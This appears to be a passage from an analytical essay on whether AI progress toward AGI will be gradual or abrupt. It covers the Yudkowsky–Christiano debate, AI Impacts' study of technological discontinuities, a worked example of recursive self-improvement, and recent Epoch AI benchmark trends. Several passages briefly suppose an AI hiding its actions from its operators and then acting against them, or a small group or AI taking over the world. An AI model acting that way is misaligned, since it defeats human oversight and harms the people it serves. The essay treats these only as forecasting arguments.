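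AI Impacts started from the low base rate of sudden jumps in technological progress and asked whether AGI was likely to be an exception. It reviewed eleven arguments that AGI might be one and found none convincing, though it considered the question open. Its usual reply was that other technologies share the feature the argument relies on and rarely progress in jumps.

Once developers have trained one AGI, they can quickly run a huge number of copies, as they can with any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, where it replaces a slightly worse one. Copying would make an existing jump more important, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

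Another argument for sudden progress is that AI's skills are uneven. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to allow on every road, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars become common. AI Impacts replied that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another. People can also often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do when a computer finds their route.

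These replies work well against objections about features that AGI shares with other technologies, but are weaker against objections about features unique to AGI, which include most of Yudkowsky's.

### Precursors with little impact

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay, and the two then debated it. In the published discussion, Yudkowsky denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology of powerful AI must have even 10% of its impact. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He says that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI company DeepMind, added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance.

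He also gives reasons why weaker AI might do little for the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if regulators take months to approve it. A small gain in ability could also cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would not act against them, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act at once.

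Christiano answered that early versions usually arrive before they matter much. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, a programming model OpenAI had released that year, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but said it was still not useful. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up programming a great deal well before any AI takeover.

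He attributed the jump in Go ratings to increased spending. Progress is easier where people have spent little, and Go had gone from the work of single programmers to that of a large team at DeepMind. He guessed that the ratings would look smooth after adjusting for spending, though he admitted that he did not know the details. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time of AGI, leaving much less room for a newcomer to jump ahead.

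This answer makes Christiano's forecast conditional, because progress could rise abruptly if spending on the crucial research does. He made a similar concession about regulation, saying that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most important example is the human brain. He estimates that chimpanzees share at least 95% of humans' brain technology, but they have nothing close to 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

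Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness or for the ability to make scientific progress. The traits evolution selects for change gradually, while others can change very quickly as side effects. AI developers will aim directly for usefulness, so an AI at a chimpanzee's level would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

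AI Impacts makes the same reply and adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and the sharing of inventions, not to vastly better individual brains. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about what a small improvement to a single AI would do.

Yudkowsky thinks the reply about selection misses what the example shows. Evolution selected early humans for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. Because natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, he concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many new fields at once, and that an AI project might find a similar change. He grants that the path may look different when people are aiming for general ability.

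Christiano expects AI developers to reach general ability early, because it is so useful that they would accept a slow or expensive system to get it. He therefore expects the first general AIs to be weaker than humans. Yudkowsky called this very plausible, but he did not think it would give the world several years to adjust, because an exciting early result could attract a hundred times as much computing power.

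AI Impacts has a partial answer to the argument that adding hardware could cause a sudden jump near AGI. If extra hardware brings unusually large gains, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it before they get close to AGI, leaving less to add at the end. The remaining disagreement is about how long it takes to get from a weak general AI to an overwhelmingly powerful one. Human evolution is a poor guide to this, because early humans could not enlarge their brains the way developers can add hardware.

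### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky also objected to treating smooth progress as the default. In his essay, Christiano takes the arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time, finds each inconclusive and returns to gradual progress as the default. Yudkowsky said someone could write the opposite essay by assuming a fast takeoff and finding weaknesses in each argument for a slow one. He thought the essay left readers to imagine competitive manufacturing industries, where many small improvements add up, and set aside abrupt cases as poor comparisons. In his view, the conclusion then depended on a reference class that nobody had defended.

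Christiano had written in the essay that he did not find abrupt progress common in history, and had asked for the best examples of it. In the discussion he offered to bet on AI progress up to 2025. He said that, to the extent Yudkowsky's views implied anything about 2015 to 2020, they had been more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought those years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected.

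AI Impacts' finished study partly answers the objection because it replaced an unstated default with a list of trends that anyone can inspect, but it can't show that AGI belongs on that list.

The base rate also depends on the question. When Shah used 5% as an example, Sempere objected that the real figure was much higher, since 12 of the 50 technologies in Sempere's sample (24%) had seen a big discontinuity at some point. Some of the 12 are doubtful. One is the modern type of transistor, invented in 1959, but a commenter cited data showing that computing power per dollar had kept growing at almost the same rate.

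Shah thought 24% was a reasonable chance of a jump over the whole history of a field, but that the particular jump at issue in AI was much less likely. Another commenter explained that Sempere's figure covers a jump at any time in a technology's development, while the debate is about a jump around AGI. If the chance were spread evenly over ten stages of development, 24% overall would mean less than 3% at each stage. The commenter acknowledged that specific reasons to expect a jump near AGI could raise the figure.

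### Fast growth without a jump

A fast takeoff could happen without a discontinuity. In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and each gain helps produce the next. AI Impacts pointed out in 2018 that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But people would experience it as one if growth became fast enough.

Christiano gave an example with numbers. At some point AI makes the whole field of AI research go twice as fast. Perhaps six months later it doubles the speed again, then again after three more months, and so on. If each interval is half as long as the one before, the total time after the first doubling is

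6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

A smooth curve passes through all these points. If *t* is the number of months since the first doubling, the speed of research, relative to its speed at that moment, is

*S* = 12 / (12 − *t*).

This gives 2 at six months, 4 at nine months and 8 at ten and a half. The curve is a hyperbola, like the one that fitted the size of naval ships. It has no jump before it becomes infinite at twelve months, though real research would hit some limit first. Daily measurements would show steady acceleration for most of the year, but yearly measurements might show a single huge leap.

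Christiano nevertheless expects AI's impact to take around a year to double at first, rather than weeks or seconds, because he thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He argues that human culture likewise overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say when that happened.

He also asked whether slow journal editors would keep Christiano's first doubling from ever happening. Christiano replied that he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers kept it from doubling.

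AI Impacts was sceptical of self-improvement for a different reason, which was that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. It did not support this claim with evidence comparable to its data on jumps. AI Impacts said that quantitative models showing very fast growth could change its mind.

AI Impacts thought a decisive strategic advantage for one group arguably required a large discontinuity. Grace thought AI or a small group could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely.

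### Jumps in AI so far

Neither of AI Impacts' two AI trends had a ten-year jump. The chess ratings ran from 1984 to 2018, and the 2018 survey mentions a jump in them of just over five years, in 2007. The annual image recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012 had begun only in 2010, so there was little earlier progress to compare AlexNet with.

Much broader data now exist. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

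At 14 points a year, that five-point rise equals just over four months of progress. The size of the jump is that figure minus the time between the two records, which was probably no more than ten weeks because GPT-6 Astra was not yet in Epoch AI's data on 1 September. This leaves a jump of two to four months. The new score was also about as high as the earlier trend allowed for. Extending that trend to mid-November gives a record of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174.

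Even this small jump is uncertain, because different editions of the index give different scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, not 169. The three-point difference is more than half of the new record's lead.

The absence of a ten-year jump means little for a field moving this fast. Such a jump would require a gain of about 140 points at once. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the best score has risen by only 48 points since. A single model could raise the best score by more than that and still fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

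The index also leaves out much of what the takeoff debate is about. An average over many tests can hide a jump in one skill. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where an Anthropic model was ahead with 167. A point on the index also does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the group's standard for an employee.

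Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2021, when he asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the amount of computing needed for a given task, or the quality of the results that a fixed budget could buy. Yudkowsky replied that this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that a related measure, the price of a given level of performance, is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology.

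### A faster trend since 2024

The clearest change in the recent data is that progress has sped up. The best score on the Epoch index rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year since then.

The first of these models also made a small jump. By AI Impacts' method, the earlier trend runs from GPT-4's 126.2 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June 2024, or 3 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, an advance of 6.6 points that would have taken 2.2 years at the old rate. It took about a quarter of a year, so the jump was about two years. This fits Grace's observation that jumps tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress, although this jump is much smaller than those she studied.

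Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had really sped up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch index, a mathematics index and the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Two straight lines described the data best, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

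The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics problems. Models are easier to train in these fields because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

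The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the acceleration on the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. In describing how it combines benchmarks, Epoch AI cautioned that its method of detecting accelerations looks for a single break, while real ones might be more continuous. On individual measures, several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well as two straight lines, so the data aren't yet enough to distinguish a single change of pace from growth that keeps speeding up.

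Steady gains with a modest jump match what Christiano expected at this stage. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because he made few firm predictions about the period before AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control. A better test of Christiano's account is whether AI has begun to double the speed of AI research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has provided some early evidence on this. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR studied the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled. This estimate covers only one company, whereas Christiano's condition concerns the whole field. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.
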